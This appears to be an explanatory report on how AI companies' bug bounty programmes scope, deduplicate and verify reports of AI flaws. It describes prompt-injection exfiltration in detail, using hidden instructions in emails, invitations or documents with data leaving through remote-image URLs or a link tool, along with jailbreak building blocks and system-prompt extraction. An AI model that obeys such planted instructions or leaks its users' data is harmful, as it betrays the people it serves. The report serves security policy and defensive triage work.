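- **Agent risks.** As well as hijacking by an attacker's text, these include a product that performs forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale. A researcher can report other harmful actions by an agent if she shows "plausible and material harm". The group also covers connections to outside tools through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, and tests of those must respect the tool owner's terms.
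- **Proprietary information.** OpenAI accepts flaws that expose its confidential information, including information about its models' reasoning.
- **Account and platform integrity.** Examples are defeating controls against automated use and manipulating the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether it trusts an account.

OpenAI still considers whether a flaw can be fixed, but in fewer cases than before. If a flaw falls outside the three groups, OpenAI may still pay for it, but only when the flaw gives a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI doesn't apply the remediation condition to prompt injection against a victim's agent, which nobody knows how to fix completely. Instead, it requires the attack to be reliable enough to work at least half the time.

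OpenAI may move reports between its safety and security bounties, depending on scope and which team owns the problem. If a flaw gives a user access to data or features beyond her permissions, the report should go to the security bounty. A report about an agent that leaks someone's files could fit either programme, and OpenAI should consider it whichever one the researcher chooses.

Jailbreaks remain outside both public bounties. OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, and invites researchers to apply. The announcement is a little ambiguous about serious jailbreaks at other times. It says that jailbreaks are out of scope, then says that general ways around the content policy are out of scope if they have no demonstrable safety or abuse impact. Its examples are trivial, such as getting the model to use rude language or repeat information that is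 easy to find with a search engine. A jailbreak with a demonstrable path to harm and a clear remedy might therefore be considered under the case-by-case rule, but the announcement doesn't promise this.

Google takes a broader view of what counts as a repair. Its March 2025 abuse rules distinguish a security vulnerability, where a loophole needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which may be part of a useful feature. Google says it often shouldn't disable a feature that carries an abuse risk, but should limit how far people can exploit it at scale. It paid for reports of both kinds, so a report could earn a reward even if the problem had no clean fix.

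Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that Google sends content complaints to the feedback tool inside each product because the tool records details, such as the user's context and the model version, that its safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This is a weak reason to keep content reports out of a bounty, since a bounty form could ask for the same details. Microsoft already asks Copilot researchers to include a conversation ID, which they get by typing a short command into the chat.

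A stronger argument for refusing jailbreak reports is that a company can't do much with the thousandth rewording of a jailbreak, and paying for it would take money and staff away from reports that lead to repairs. But a problem can be more dangerous to users because it is hard to fix. A company that refuses all such reports may also miss the unusual one that shows the problem is worse than it thought. The separate safety channels are a reasonable compromise if somebody reads the reports sent there, but outsiders can't tell that from a published policy.

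Microsoft's Copilot bounty generally doesn't pay for vulnerability patterns if the company is already investigating broad mitigations for them. Companies also differ on reports whose only remedy is a warning in the documentation. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads to one, while Microsoft excluded such reports from its 2026 event.

### Three reports under four sets of rules

Suppose a researcher has three findings. In the first, she provokes a chatbot into insulting her. In the second, a chatbot reveals its system prompt (the hidden setup text its maker wrote), which contains no passwords or personal data. In the third, a version of the hidden-email attack, an agent sends its user's private files to a stranger without asking the user. The table shows how each company would probably treat these findings in a product its programme covers.

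| Company | Rude answer | Leaked system prompt | Email that makes an agent forward private files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Out of scope; use in-product feedback | **Unclear**; the March 2025 rules would have excluded it | In scope as a leak of sensitive data |
| OpenAI | Out of scope for both bounties; use the model behaviour form | **Unclear**; it might count as proprietary information | In scope for the safety bounty if it works at least half the time |
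| Microsoft | No bounty, but the security team may investigate | Out of scope; not a vulnerability | In scope, as Critical or Important |
| Anthropic | Out of scope; email the safety address | Probably out of scope, though the policy doesn't name system prompts | **Unclear** |

None of the largest AI developers pays for reports of rude answers, but Microsoft may investigate them. Its classification lists content issues including offensive language, hate speech, self-harm, unfair treatment of particular groups, and information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that isn't readily available. Microsoft gives these issues no severity rating. It decides only whether to investigate, considering how detailed the response was, whether the information was already available, and how the user interacted with the model. It would presumably not investigate a chatbot that insulted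 a user who had repeatedly asked for insults. Microsoft's security team can't accept reports of child sexual abuse material and directs people to other reporting tools.

The companies differ more on whether extracting a system prompt is in scope. Google's March 2025 rules accepted an extracted prompt only if it contained sensitive information, and it is unclear whether Google kept that condition in its October 2025 programme. OpenAI's safety bounty covers flaws that expose proprietary information, which seems to include a system prompt that the company has never published. But OpenAI's security bounty excludes issues with the content of model responses unless they have a further security impact, so a reviewer could reasonably reject the report. Microsoft says that extracting a system prompt is not a vulnerability, whichever method the attacker used. One advantage of that rule is that it discourages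 product teams from keeping secrets in the prompt.

Three of the four companies clearly accept the forwarded files, and the remaining doubts are about how much they would pay. Microsoft's rating depends on whether the attack needs any action from the victim. The attack is Critical if the agent processes new mail on its own, and Important if the victim must click a link in the message. Microsoft's wording doesn't settle which rating applies if she only asks for her daily inbox summary, because she has then interacted with the agent but not with anything the attacker sent. The rating could halve the award, since the best report of inference manipulation earns $8,000 if Critical and $4,000 if Important.

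At Anthropic, it is unclear whether the report qualifies at all. Piao and colleagues counted the company among those that explain which AI flaws they accept, yet neither its bounty policy nor its disclosure policy mentions prompt injection. An analyst could argue that the agent's obedience to the email is a model response, which the policy excludes. The researcher could answer that her complaint is about files leaving the account, and that Anthropic already accepts reports of commands that get past Claude Code's permission prompt. Her case would be stronger if the agent was supposed to ask before sending anything and didn't. If Anthropic had never promised such a check, she would have to persuade the company that its absence was a flaw in the code.

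## When do two reports describe the same flaw?

Disclosure programmes for ordinary software usually merge two reports if one repair fixes both. A programmer can change the faulty code, repeat both attacks and check whether either still works. An AI assistant that obeys hidden text has no equivalent line of code to fix. A company that receives eight different prompt injections could reasonably count them as one flaw, eight flaws or something in between, and the choice can change the total bounty eightfold.

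### How programmes count ordinary bugs

The CVE Program gives publicly disclosed vulnerabilities their identifiers. It authorises software makers, researchers and others to assign these identifiers as CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs. Under the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, a CNA should "assign different CVE IDs to different, Independently Fixable Vulnerabilities". If the CNA is unsure whether two issues are independently fixable, it should give them a single identifier. Conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination also count as one vulnerability. The rules give the example of a buffer overflow (a program writing past the end of its allotted memory) that occurs only when a number first grows too large for its storage.

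An older edition, MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules* (2018), defines a bug as independently fixable if somebody could write a code fix for that bug alone, whether or not the vendor chooses to fix it that way. The type of vulnerability had previously helped decide the count. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft for comment, proposed using independent fixes instead.

Bounty platforms tend to apply a slightly different test and ask whether one fix would stop both attacks. Suppose fifteen pages of a website share a function that prints a visitor's input without cleaning it. A developer could clean the input on each page separately, so a strict reader of MITRE's definition would count fifteen bugs. But the developer could also repair the shared function once, so if each page were reported separately, fourteen of the reports would be duplicates under Intigriti's test. The CVE Program lets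 the CNA judge what "independently fixable" means. This is workable because a CNA can merge or split identifiers later, whereas a bounty programme can't easily take money back.

Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* sums up its approach as "touch the code (or make a change), pay the bug" and gives three examples. Ten SQL injections in different parts of an application are normally ten findings, because each needs its own fix. Fifteen cross-site scripting reports that use three input parameters are usually three findings, because each parameter has one function that handles it wherever it appears. Fifty pages that lack protection against forged requests may be a single finding if switching it on would protect the whole site. But if 45 of the 50 pages already have the protection, the other five are separate findings.

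Bugcrowd counts the repairs that the code would need, so a company can't merge the ten SQL injections by putting a filter in front of the application. A filter might block all ten attacks, but somebody will eventually find a way past it, and the code underneath will still be vulnerable.

HackerOne gives more weight to where the flaw is. *Agentic Duplicate Detection* describes an automated system that looks for earlier reports with similar words, meaning or technical details, then compares the type of flaw, the target, the method and the root cause. Two SQL injections at different endpoints (addresses where an application accepts requests) are not duplicates, even if poor input checking caused both. Yet HackerOne's payment standards allow a company to treat later reports of a widespread problem as duplicates if the repair already planned would cover them. In one example, four vulnerable parameters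 each need a different line of code changed, and the researcher earns four full bounties. In another, seven reports affect much of a small application, and the researcher earns three bounties and a bonus. Two analysts at the same company could therefore reach different answers if they followed different HackerOne pages.

Google's March 2025 abuse rules left more to the discretion of its reward panel, which could decide that one report contained several bugs, or that several reports were so closely related that they deserved one reward. The rules didn't define "closely related". Google marks a report as a "duplicate" only when an outside researcher has already reported the flaw, and gives a different reason for closing the report when its own staff found the flaw first.

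### Eight reports about one assistant

Suppose the email assistant can now also read calendar invitations and shared documents. An attacker can plant instructions in an email, an invitation or a document, so each is an *entry channel*. Private data can leave by two *exit paths*. The first is a remote image. The assistant's answer includes a picture stored on the attacker's server, with the stolen text in the picture's web address, and the user's mail program sends that address to the server when it loads the picture. The second is a link tool that lets the assistant open web pages, whose addresses can also carry stolen text.

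The company receives eight reports, all with differently worded instructions.

| Entry channel | Exit by remote image | Exit by link tool |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 3 reports | 1 report |
| Calendar invitation | 1 report | 1 report |
| Shared document | 1 report | 1 report |

An analyst could compare these reports in at least five ways. For illustration, the last column is based on the company paying $5,000 for each distinct flaw.

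| What the analyst compares | Two reports match if | Distinct flaws | Total bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack text | The planted instructions have the same or nearly the same wording | 8 | $40,000 |
| Entry and exit together | The instructions arrive in the same kind of content and the data leaves the same way | 6 | $30,000 |
| Entry channel | The instructions arrive in the same kind of content | 3 | $15,000 |
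| Exit path | The data leaves the same way | 2 | $10,000 |
| Root cause | The same underlying defect makes both attacks possible | 1 | $5,000 |

The count of one assumes that the defect is the model's tendency to obey text it reads.

Comparing attack text is quick, and a program can do most of it. It also protects researchers from vague claims that somebody else sent something similar. But the wording is the easiest part of an attack to change. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) assembles 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play, false claims of authority and text encodings. These give more than 100 million valid combinations, even with at most one encoding or similar transformation in each. If every variant worked and earned $5,000, the payouts would exceed $500 billion.

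Timm and colleagues kept the mechanism of most public jailbreaks they used but rewrote the text, because they expected companies to have patched the well-known versions. A company that compares only the text of attacks would treat a rewritten jailbreak as a new flaw. It could also wrongly merge two reports that use the same text, one in an email and the other in a calendar invitation, even though the second shows that strangers can reach the assistant by another route.

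The main argument for comparing entry channels is that a report can reveal one the company didn't know about. For example, the company may not have known that the assistant reads the description field of an invitation, or that a stranger's invitation appears in the calendar before the user accepts it. A report that shows this is useful even if the data leaves by a route the company already knows. But an email assistant has to read email, so the company can't close that channel without removing the product's main function. If it counts email as one flaw, the researcher who found the leak through the link tool gets nothing, even though her report may be the only sign that blocking remote images won't be enough.

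Counting exit paths is closer to how a company would repair the assistant. If the mail program stops loading remote images in the assistant's answers, the attacks in all five image reports fail, no matter where the instructions came from or how the attacker worded them. But under this method, a researcher gets no credit for discovering the calendar channel, which might make the attack much easier to carry out. The count also depends on how broadly the analyst describes an exit. "Data leaves in a web request" covers both images and links, so a company that preferred that description would count one flaw.

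An entry and an exit together describe a complete attack. *My finding was marked Duplicate and I disagree*, a help page from the security platform Cantina, allows a researcher to ask for another review if she has proof of a different root cause or attack path. A new combination of entry and exit would presumably be a different path, so all six combinations might count as separate findings.

The drawback is that combinations multiply. Three reports (email to image, calendar to link and document to image) would show the company every channel and path in this example, and anyone who read them could predict the other three combinations. A product with ten entry channels and five exit paths would have fifty combinations, although ten well-chosen reports could reveal every channel and path. HackerOne's payment standards address this problem in ordinary software by giving a report less value if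 the flaw is trivial to find once somebody knows the pattern. If the company treated the eight reports as one widespread problem and followed HackerOne's practice of paying three full rewards and a bonus, it would pay $15,000 plus the bonus.

### When the root cause is the model's obedience

Companies usually merge reports about ordinary software by root cause, which stops them from paying repeatedly for symptoms of one defect. All eight attacks work because the model obeys text that it reads. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of weakness types, explains in *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* that language models are designed to treat all instructions as legitimate, so they often cannot tell malicious instructions from acceptable ones.

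If the company treats this as the root cause, every prompt injection reported after the first would be a duplicate, even an attack that deletes the user's mailbox through a feature nobody had tested. The company would pay $5,000 only once, because it can't repair the cause and the first report would stay open indefinitely.

Ordinary disclosure programmes don't describe causes this broadly. SQL injection happens because an application mixes a user's data with its own commands, but a company doesn't close every SQL injection report as a duplicate of the first. A root cause is useful for counting flaws only if somebody can fix it. "The model obeys text it reads" explains why the eight attacks are possible, but an engineer can't tell from it what to change.

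The CVE Program has a rule for a similar problem, in which one product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functions. If there is a secure way to use those functions, each known vulnerable implementation gets its own identifier. If there is no secure way, all the products share one identifier. If the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) doesn't know whether a secure way exists, it should assign separate identifiers. Someone who believes that no product can safely let a language model read untrusted text could use this rule to argue for one identifier covering the whole industry.

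CNAs haven't done that. A November 2026 copy of the Common Weakness Enumeration entry shows 29 CVE records with its label. One reason for assigning them separately appears in the minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the CVE Program. The programme's AI working group had emphasised that most issues arise in the applications that use models, not in the models themselves. The group was drafting a playbook on when flaws in AI-enabled products should receive identifiers, and the board discussed the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

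People can still disagree, because nobody has settled what a secure way of using a language model would be. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* criticized an earlier edition of the rules for remaining ambiguous about vulnerabilities in upstream dependencies, protocols and frameworks. A language model inside another company's email assistant is an upstream dependency that is harder to judge than most.

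CVE records are also of little help in identifying duplicate reports about hosted assistants. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve CVE identifiers for flaws on its own servers, and it doesn't assign them for fixes that only add another layer of defence. A researcher could search the CVE list for earlier reports of her attack on such a service and find none, even if the company had already received several.

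### Counting the repairs a company can make

A more workable approach is to count repairs. The analyst looks for the smallest set of changes that the company could feasibly make to stop every reported attack. Two reports are duplicates if the same change in that set would stop both attacks.

The eight reports describe two flaws. The company can fix the flaw behind five of them by no longer loading remote images in the assistant's answers. It can fix the flaw behind the other three by requiring the user's approval before the link tool opens an unfamiliar address. The first image report and the first link report each earn $5,000, for a total of $10,000.

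The CVE Program's wording supports a count of two less clearly. A programmer could block images only in answers based on calendar invitations, which would fix the calendar-to-image report alone. On a strict reading of MITRE's definition, all six combinations are therefore independently fixable. That would be an odd way to repair the assistant, and a CNA could reasonably use its judgement to prefer the simpler changes. To avoid this ambiguity, a bounty programme should state whether it counts the repairs somebody could make separately or the fewest repairs that would fix all six combinations.

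Here, counting repairs gives the same number as counting exit paths only because of how the assistant works. If images and links both passed through one gateway with a list of permitted sites, a single repair might stop all eight attacks. The researchers couldn't know from outside how the assistant handles images and links. The company also has a financial reason to describe its planned repair as broadly as possible, close seven reports as duplicates, and then ship something narrower.

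Bugcrowd's rule for widespread flaws offers some protection by treating each gap left by a general repair as a new finding that deserves its own reward. The company should therefore keep the eight reports and retest every attack after the repair. If the calendar-to-link attack still works, the company was wrong to merge it, and paying its finder then seems fairer than waiting for somebody to report it again.

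The company may also want to stop receiving reports while it works on a fix. Anderson suggests that Intigriti's customers put a widespread kind of flaw out of scope until they have fixed its structural cause. Reports that arrived before the change should still count as valid and unique under the usual test. This would work for remote images, which the company can block and then put back in scope, but an exclusion for prompt injection in general might never end.

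The calendar report doesn't require a third repair, but it may persuade the company to make the first two sooner, so even a fair count of repairs can undervalue the information it provides. HackerOne's standards would let the company pay in full for a later report that substantially changed its understanding of a problem's scope or impact. The company could reasonably pay a bonus for the first calendar report and the first document report, as long as it didn't also pay for each reworded email.

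#### If the company only retrains the model

Suppose the company leaves images and links alone and retrains the model to ignore instructions in emails, invitations and documents. The attacks still work, but much less often. One change has weakened all eight reported attacks, so the company might claim that there was only one flaw.

That would bring back the problem with the broad root cause, because the company could pay $5,000 and leave both exit paths open. To avoid this, the count has to include only changes that stop the reported behaviour. Retraining may be well worth doing, but it only makes the behaviour rarer, so the image repair and the link repair are still the only two changes that count.

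Counting flaws by the available repairs doesn't work well when retraining is the only option. Suppose hidden text in a document makes the assistant give its user a false summary. No data leaves the account, so the company has no exit path to close, and it can't check every summary against the original. The count would then be zero, even though there is clearly a flaw. The company could keep one open record for attacks of this kind and publish it as a known issue. It might still owe the researcher a reward, because Bugcrowd recommends one for an eligible vulnerability report that leads the company to make a change, and adding her attack to the training data is a change.

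#### If an attack defeats an earlier repair

Now suppose the company blocks remote images except from a short list of trusted sites. A ninth researcher finds that one of the trusted sites forwards requests to the attacker's server. The company has to change its list or how it checks the site, so this is a new finding if findings are counted by repairs. HackerOne would also treat a bypass of the fix for a resolved report as a new report and expect the company to pay. The CVE Program lets a CNA either give the weakness left by an incomplete fix a new identifier or use the existing one.

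The answer is less clear if the earlier repair was a filter that tries to recognise malicious instructions. The ninth researcher might reword the attack until the filter misses it. Under the CVE Program's rules, getting past an inherently imperfect detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Rewording an attack until it gets through would probably meet neither condition, unless almost any rewording worked.

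HackerOne's payment standards, by contrast, call for a second full bounty when a new attack gets past a filter. The two approaches are compatible because an identifier helps people discuss a vulnerability, while a bounty pays for useful work. But paying for every rewording of an attack would be expensive, so an AI company would do better to leave the original report open until it has a fix that doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's words.

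A new report that matches an old, resolved one also isn't necessarily a duplicate. HackerOne's automated system flags such matches for investigation because the first fix may have been incomplete or a later change may have brought the flaw back. In an AI product, that change could be retraining.

HackerOne forbids researchers from holding back bypasses to earn several bounties, and it encourages companies to pay a bonus when the original report includes bypasses. A researcher who knows about both the image and the trusted-site problem should therefore report them together. She is more likely to do so if the company has been generous with bonuses.

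### Jailbreaks and "first reporter wins"

In 2024 Google found it hard to write rules for duplicate jailbreaks that were consistent with its "first reporter wins" approach. That approach requires the company to specify what the first reporter found.

The five comparisons suggest why duplicates are harder to identify among jailbreaks than among attacks on the email assistant. In a simple jailbreak, the entry channel is nearly always the chat and the exit path is nearly always the model's answer, so comparing either or both puts almost every report in one group. The analyst can then compare only the attack text, which produces an almost unlimited number of findings, or a root cause such as "the model's safeguards are imperfect", which produces one.

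Counting repairs is also less helpful for jailbreaks. A company can stop an email assistant from loading remote images, but it can't stop a chatbot from answering. It can filter the answers, but the filter has to recognise harmful content in every form and will sometimes fail. A jailbreak that exploits an ordinary coding error in the filter might have a separate repair, but one that persuades the model to describe a weapon in an unusual way probably doesn't.

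Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and other AI flaws outside its scope. It hoped to develop objective ways to assess these flaws, including ways to classify their impact and identify duplicates. No result is apparent in its later rules, which still excluded jailbreaks, and the March 2025 version had no separate test for duplicate AI reports. Bounties devoted to universal jailbreaks avoid part of this difficulty by setting their own prize rules.

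### Why a shared category is not enough

Two reports in the same category of a classification scheme may describe different flaws, because people designed these schemes for purposes other than identifying duplicates, and each scheme sorts attacks by a different feature.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists the main risks for applications built on language models. The list includes prompt injection, denial of service and data poisoning, as Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* notes. All eight reports about the email assistant would fall under prompt injection. The list helps in deciding what to test, but using it to identify duplicates would give the same result as using the broad root cause.

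Bugcrowd's Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy helps analysts give similar flaws a consistent starting priority. Two flaws can have the same category and priority but need different repairs, as Bugcrowd's example of ten SQL injections shows. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for generative AI, classifies jailbreaks by the attacker's technique. This is better than comparing exact words, because it can group two role-play attacks that have no sentence in common. But a repair for one might not stop the other.

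The Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, comes closest to describing causes. Its prompt injection entry, CWE-1427, is at a level of detail that the catalogue prefers for recording root causes. Yet the CVE records with this label describe very different problems:

- In GitLab, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, according to GCVE's *CWE-1427*. GitLab fixed the flaw in three release lines.
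- In REMS, a product from OpsTree Solutions, a logged-in user could get a chat assistant to reveal its hidden system prompt. Microsoft wouldn't call this a vulnerability in its own products.
- In DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source project, the flaw was in a particular function for finding documents. Version 2.53.0 fixed it, and its CVE record also carries a second label, for accepting untrusted data along with trusted data.

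Two products can share a weakness label and still each have their own vulnerability. GitLab's repair, for example, did not fix DeepSeek-Reasonix. Two reports about the same product can also share a label and describe different vulnerabilities, but they are easier to mistake for duplicates because they arrive in the same queue.

Two reports with different labels can also be duplicates. Under the guidance for CWE-1427, another entry may fit better if the core problem is jailbreaking or building prompts from third-party sources that the product shouldn't have trusted, as may happen in indirect prompt injection. CWE-1426 covers products that fail to check a model's output. One analyst might label the email-to-image attack by the untrusted email and another by the unchecked image, though both would be describing the same attack.

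Automatic clustering has a similar limitation. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) converted simple harmful prompts into numbers that represent their meaning, then grouped the prompts with similar meanings. The groups matched the study's hand-made categories of cyberattack well enough that the researchers treated them as support for those categories. This is good evidence that the method can group prompts by what an attacker is asking for. But two people can ask for the same malicious program and use entirely different weaknesses to get it, so a cluster of similar requests can include different flaws.

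The same study shows how much the form of a prompt can matter. A detector called LlamaPromptGuard-86M flagged 2,102 of 114,912 simple prompts as malicious, or about 2%, but 68,992 of the same number of composed prompts, or 60%. The composed prompts presumably put harmful requests inside attack techniques. Clustering only the simple prompts leaves out these techniques, which a company would most want to compare when deciding whether two jailbreaks were the same.

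*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used a simpler method to clean up a dataset. It compared the first 150 characters of jailbreaks from one collection with 76 prompts from another, and treated matches as the same prompt. It used these matches to find jailbreaks with inconsistent dates, and removed 18. This is a sensible check for copied text, but a researcher in a bounty program could defeat it by adding a new opening paragraph.

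Timm and colleagues come closer to comparing weaknesses, because they recorded the building blocks in each jailbreak. They tested 500 expert-assembled jailbreaks and counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They found 385 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 231 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company that paid $5,000 for each distinct combination would owe more than $1.9 million for the Grok results alone.

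Grok probably did not have 385 separate flaws. The experts relied on a small set of effective building blocks, and Timm and colleagues concluded that the experts were exploiting the same weak points that random combinations had already exposed. Their evidence was that the success rates of experts and random search ranked ten pairings of model and subject area in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean an identical order). This supports their conclusion only loosely, because both methods could do well against Grok's cyber safeguards for different reasons, and a correlation between average success rates doesn't show whether two particular jailbreaks share a weakness.

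A direct test would be to block one technique, such as false claims of authority, and run all 385 jailbreaks again. Those that stopped working would share a dependency on that technique. A jailbreak that still worked might combine several techniques and fail only when the company blocked two of them. If each of those two had already been reported, an analyst would have to decide whether the jailbreak duplicated one report, both or neither.

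## How do triage teams check a flaw that appears only some of the time?

An analyst might send the reported email, with its hidden instructions, to a test account and ask the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. If the assistant writes an ordinary summary and sends no message from the account, the report may be wrong. The same result could also come from an attack that works four times in ten, since it would fail in six of every ten tests on average.

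### Why an accurate report can fail

A language model writes its answer in small pieces. For each piece, it calculates how probable each possible continuation is, and most products then choose partly at random among the more likely ones. One different word near the start can change the rest of the answer, so the assistant might follow the hidden instructions on the third attempt and ignore them on the fourth.

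The analyst may also be testing a slightly different system from the one the researcher used. Google found that closely related models can respond differently in ways that aren't obvious. The company may have retrained the model or rewritten the system prompt since the report arrived. If the researcher spent six messages preparing the model and the analyst pastes in only the seventh, the attack will probably fail. An assistant with a memory may also have kept something from an earlier conversation that the researcher has forgotten.

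She can help the analyst by recording the whole conversation, the time, the model's name, how many attempts she made, and how many worked. She usually can't see the system prompt or the exact model version, which is why Google said in 2024 that it would look for ways to collect such details without harming users' privacy. The conversation ID that Microsoft asks for may help in the same way. A company's log could prove that the assistant forwarded the mail once, even if nobody can make it happen again, but it wouldn't show how often the attack works.

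In the first year of Google's AI bounty programme, one in six AI reports led to a change, close to the rate in its other programmes. Google therefore probably wasn't closing an unusual number of AI reports because it couldn't reproduce the flaws, though it didn't say how many it closed for that reason.

Most of the newer figures cover payments. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo that produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. heise's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025* puts Google's 2025 payments for AI flaws at $890,000. That is almost 18 times the first-year total, though the Tokyo event may account for nearly half of the 2025 amount. Google's review doesn't give the number of AI reports for the year or the share that led to a change, so outsiders can't tell whether the one-in-six figure still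 holds.

### What "at least 50% of the time" means

OpenAI requires that an attack hijacking a victim's agent work at least half the time. Its announcement doesn't specify how many trials are needed to show this, who runs them, or whether each must start in a fresh conversation.

The number of trials strongly affects how reliable the check is. Suppose an analyst runs ten trials and accepts the report if at least five succeed. If the attack's true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* trials is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which trials succeed. Adding the results for five to ten successes gives the chance of passing. An attack with a true rate of 60% should pass and does so about 83% of the time, but one with a true rate of 40% should fail and still passes about 37%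 of the time.

| True success rate | Chance of passing with 10 trials | With 20 trials | With 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37% | 24% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 59% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 87% | 98% |

A hundred trials are usually enough to tell an attack that works 40% of the time from one that works 60% of the time. If an attack works almost exactly half the time, no practical number of trials would reliably show whether its success rate is above or below 50%.

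A researcher can make an attack look more reliable than it is without falsifying any results. If her attack works 40% of the time and she runs three batches of ten, there is about a 75% chance that at least one batch contains five or more successes. She could submit only that batch. The analyst should run new trials or ask for a record of every attempt.

To save time, the company could start with ten trials, accept the report if eight or more succeed, reject it if two or fewer do, and run a hundred trials only for results in between. If the attack's true success rate were 40% or 60%, the first stage would give the wrong answer about 1% of the time. An attack that nearly always works would almost never need the second stage.

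An attack that meets the 50% rule has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing ten times in a row, so an analyst who sees ten failures can close the report with little risk of a mistake, provided the test conditions match.

But the rule is a poor measure of danger. An attacker who sends an email with a 5% success rate to 1,000 people can expect to hijack about 50 agents. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 20 such emails to one person has about a 64% chance that at least one works. The company also benefits from partial repairs under this rule. If retraining cuts an attack's success rate from 60% to 40%, later reports of it no longer qualify, although the attack still succeeds two-thirds as often as before.

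How reliably a researcher can reproduce a flaw can affect who counts as the first reporter. Apple rewards only the first "complete and actionable" report of an issue, which must include a reliable way to reproduce it, even if somebody else reported the issue earlier. A researcher who notices an intermittent flaw in March could lose the reward to one who works out in April how to trigger it every time.

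### Flaws that appear once in a hundred times

Google's triage staff worried about behaviour that occurs in about one attempt in a hundred. An analyst who makes 100 attempts has about a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the analyst needs 299 attempts, which take about five hours at a minute each. A script could do it faster, but it would have to reset the inbox and the assistant's memory before each attempt.

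If an attack never works in *n* attempts, its true rate is probably below about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level, though this shortcut is inaccurate when *n* is very small. A hundred failures suggest a rate below 3%, while ten failures rule out only rates above about 26%. An attack that works one time in five could therefore fail ten times in a row, and an analyst who closes the report as invalid after ten attempts may be rejecting a researcher's valid finding because of bad luck.

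Sometimes the analyst can avoid most of these trials by testing the approval step instead of the model. In the email example, the researcher's recording shows the command the assistant issued to send the mail. The analyst can run that command directly in a test system and see whether the product sends the message without asking the user. The analyst still needs evidence that an outsider can make the model issue the command, but one logged success may be enough.

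This doesn't work for a jailbreak or a false summary, because the problem is the model's answer itself. The analyst then has to decide how many times to try to reproduce the flaw, given the harm it could cause.

### Replaying an old attack beside a new one

Repeated trials can also help identify duplicates after a repair. The company keeps the attack from the old report and reruns it on the repaired product, along with the attack from the new report.

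| Old attack | New attack | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The reports are duplicates, if the new attack worked before the repair |
| Works | Works | The repair failed, or a later change undid it |
| Fails | Works | The new report describes a new flaw, or the repair was too narrow |
| Works | Fails | The repair failed, and the new report needs more information |

Suppose the company has stopped loading remote images in the assistant's answers, and both the old email attack and a new calendar attack now fail. To find out whether the calendar attack ever worked, the analyst needs a copy of the old product, including the old model. If the attack worked there, the same repair stopped both attacks, and the new report is a duplicate under the usual test. If it never worked, the report may be wrong, and on HackerOne the difference between those two outcomes is seven points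 for the researcher.

If both attacks still work, they may have different causes. The image repair might have failed, and the new attack might send data through the link tool, which the company never changed. The analyst has to wait until the image repair works and then replay both attacks again.

When only the new attack works, the company needs to make another change, so the researcher has a good claim to a separate reward if the company bases rewards on the number of repairs. The replay alone can't show whether the company should record the problem as a new flaw or an incomplete fix, so somebody has to look at what the earlier repair changed.

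A repair can also stop one recorded attack but not another. Researchers at the security company 1Password tested patches written by AI and found that 49.3% left at least one existing exploit path open, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026). The figure doesn't cover patches written by people, but a company that uses AI to repair its products has good reason to replay every recorded attack.

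Replays are least conclusive when the only repair is retraining. If retraining has cut the hidden email's success rate from 40% to 2%, ten failures in a row are strong evidence of improvement, because an attack that still worked 40% of the time would fail all ten times only about 0.6% of the time. But they are weak evidence of a complete fix. An attack with a 2% success rate would fail even 20 times in a row about two-thirds of the time, and the analyst would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

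Comparing two attacks that rarely succeed takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 2% and a 5% success rate, a standard researchers commonly aim for, an analyst would need nearly 600 runs of each attack. The old attack may also fail only because the company trained the model on its exact words, so trying a few reworded versions is a better test than running the original another hundred times.

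### Reports about AI and reports written with AI

Few teams can run hundreds of trials for each report, especially now that they receive so many more reports. Reports about AI products and reports written with AI have both increased. These increases are separate, because a person can write up a prompt injection without a chatbot, and a chatbot can produce a report about a memory error in an ordinary software library.

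In a May 2026 post, GitHub welcomed research done with AI tools as long as the researcher verified the finding and supplied a working demonstration. But it generally doesn't accept reports of prompt injection through content that a user chose to give an AI tool, because it considers trusting that content the user's decision.

Growth in AI vulnerability reports is hard to measure. HackerOne (2025) announced that these reports had risen 210% in a year and valid reports of prompt injection 540%. The 222% rise in its 2026 report covers two years. If both figures use the same measure, every 100 reports in 2024 became 310 in 2025 and 322 in 2026, so growth almost stopped in the second year.

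The measure may have changed, though. HackerOne also said in 2025 that the number of programmes with AI in scope had risen 270% in one year. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said the number had doubled in two years. Together, those figures would mean almost half the programmes dropped AI in the second year, which seems unlikely.

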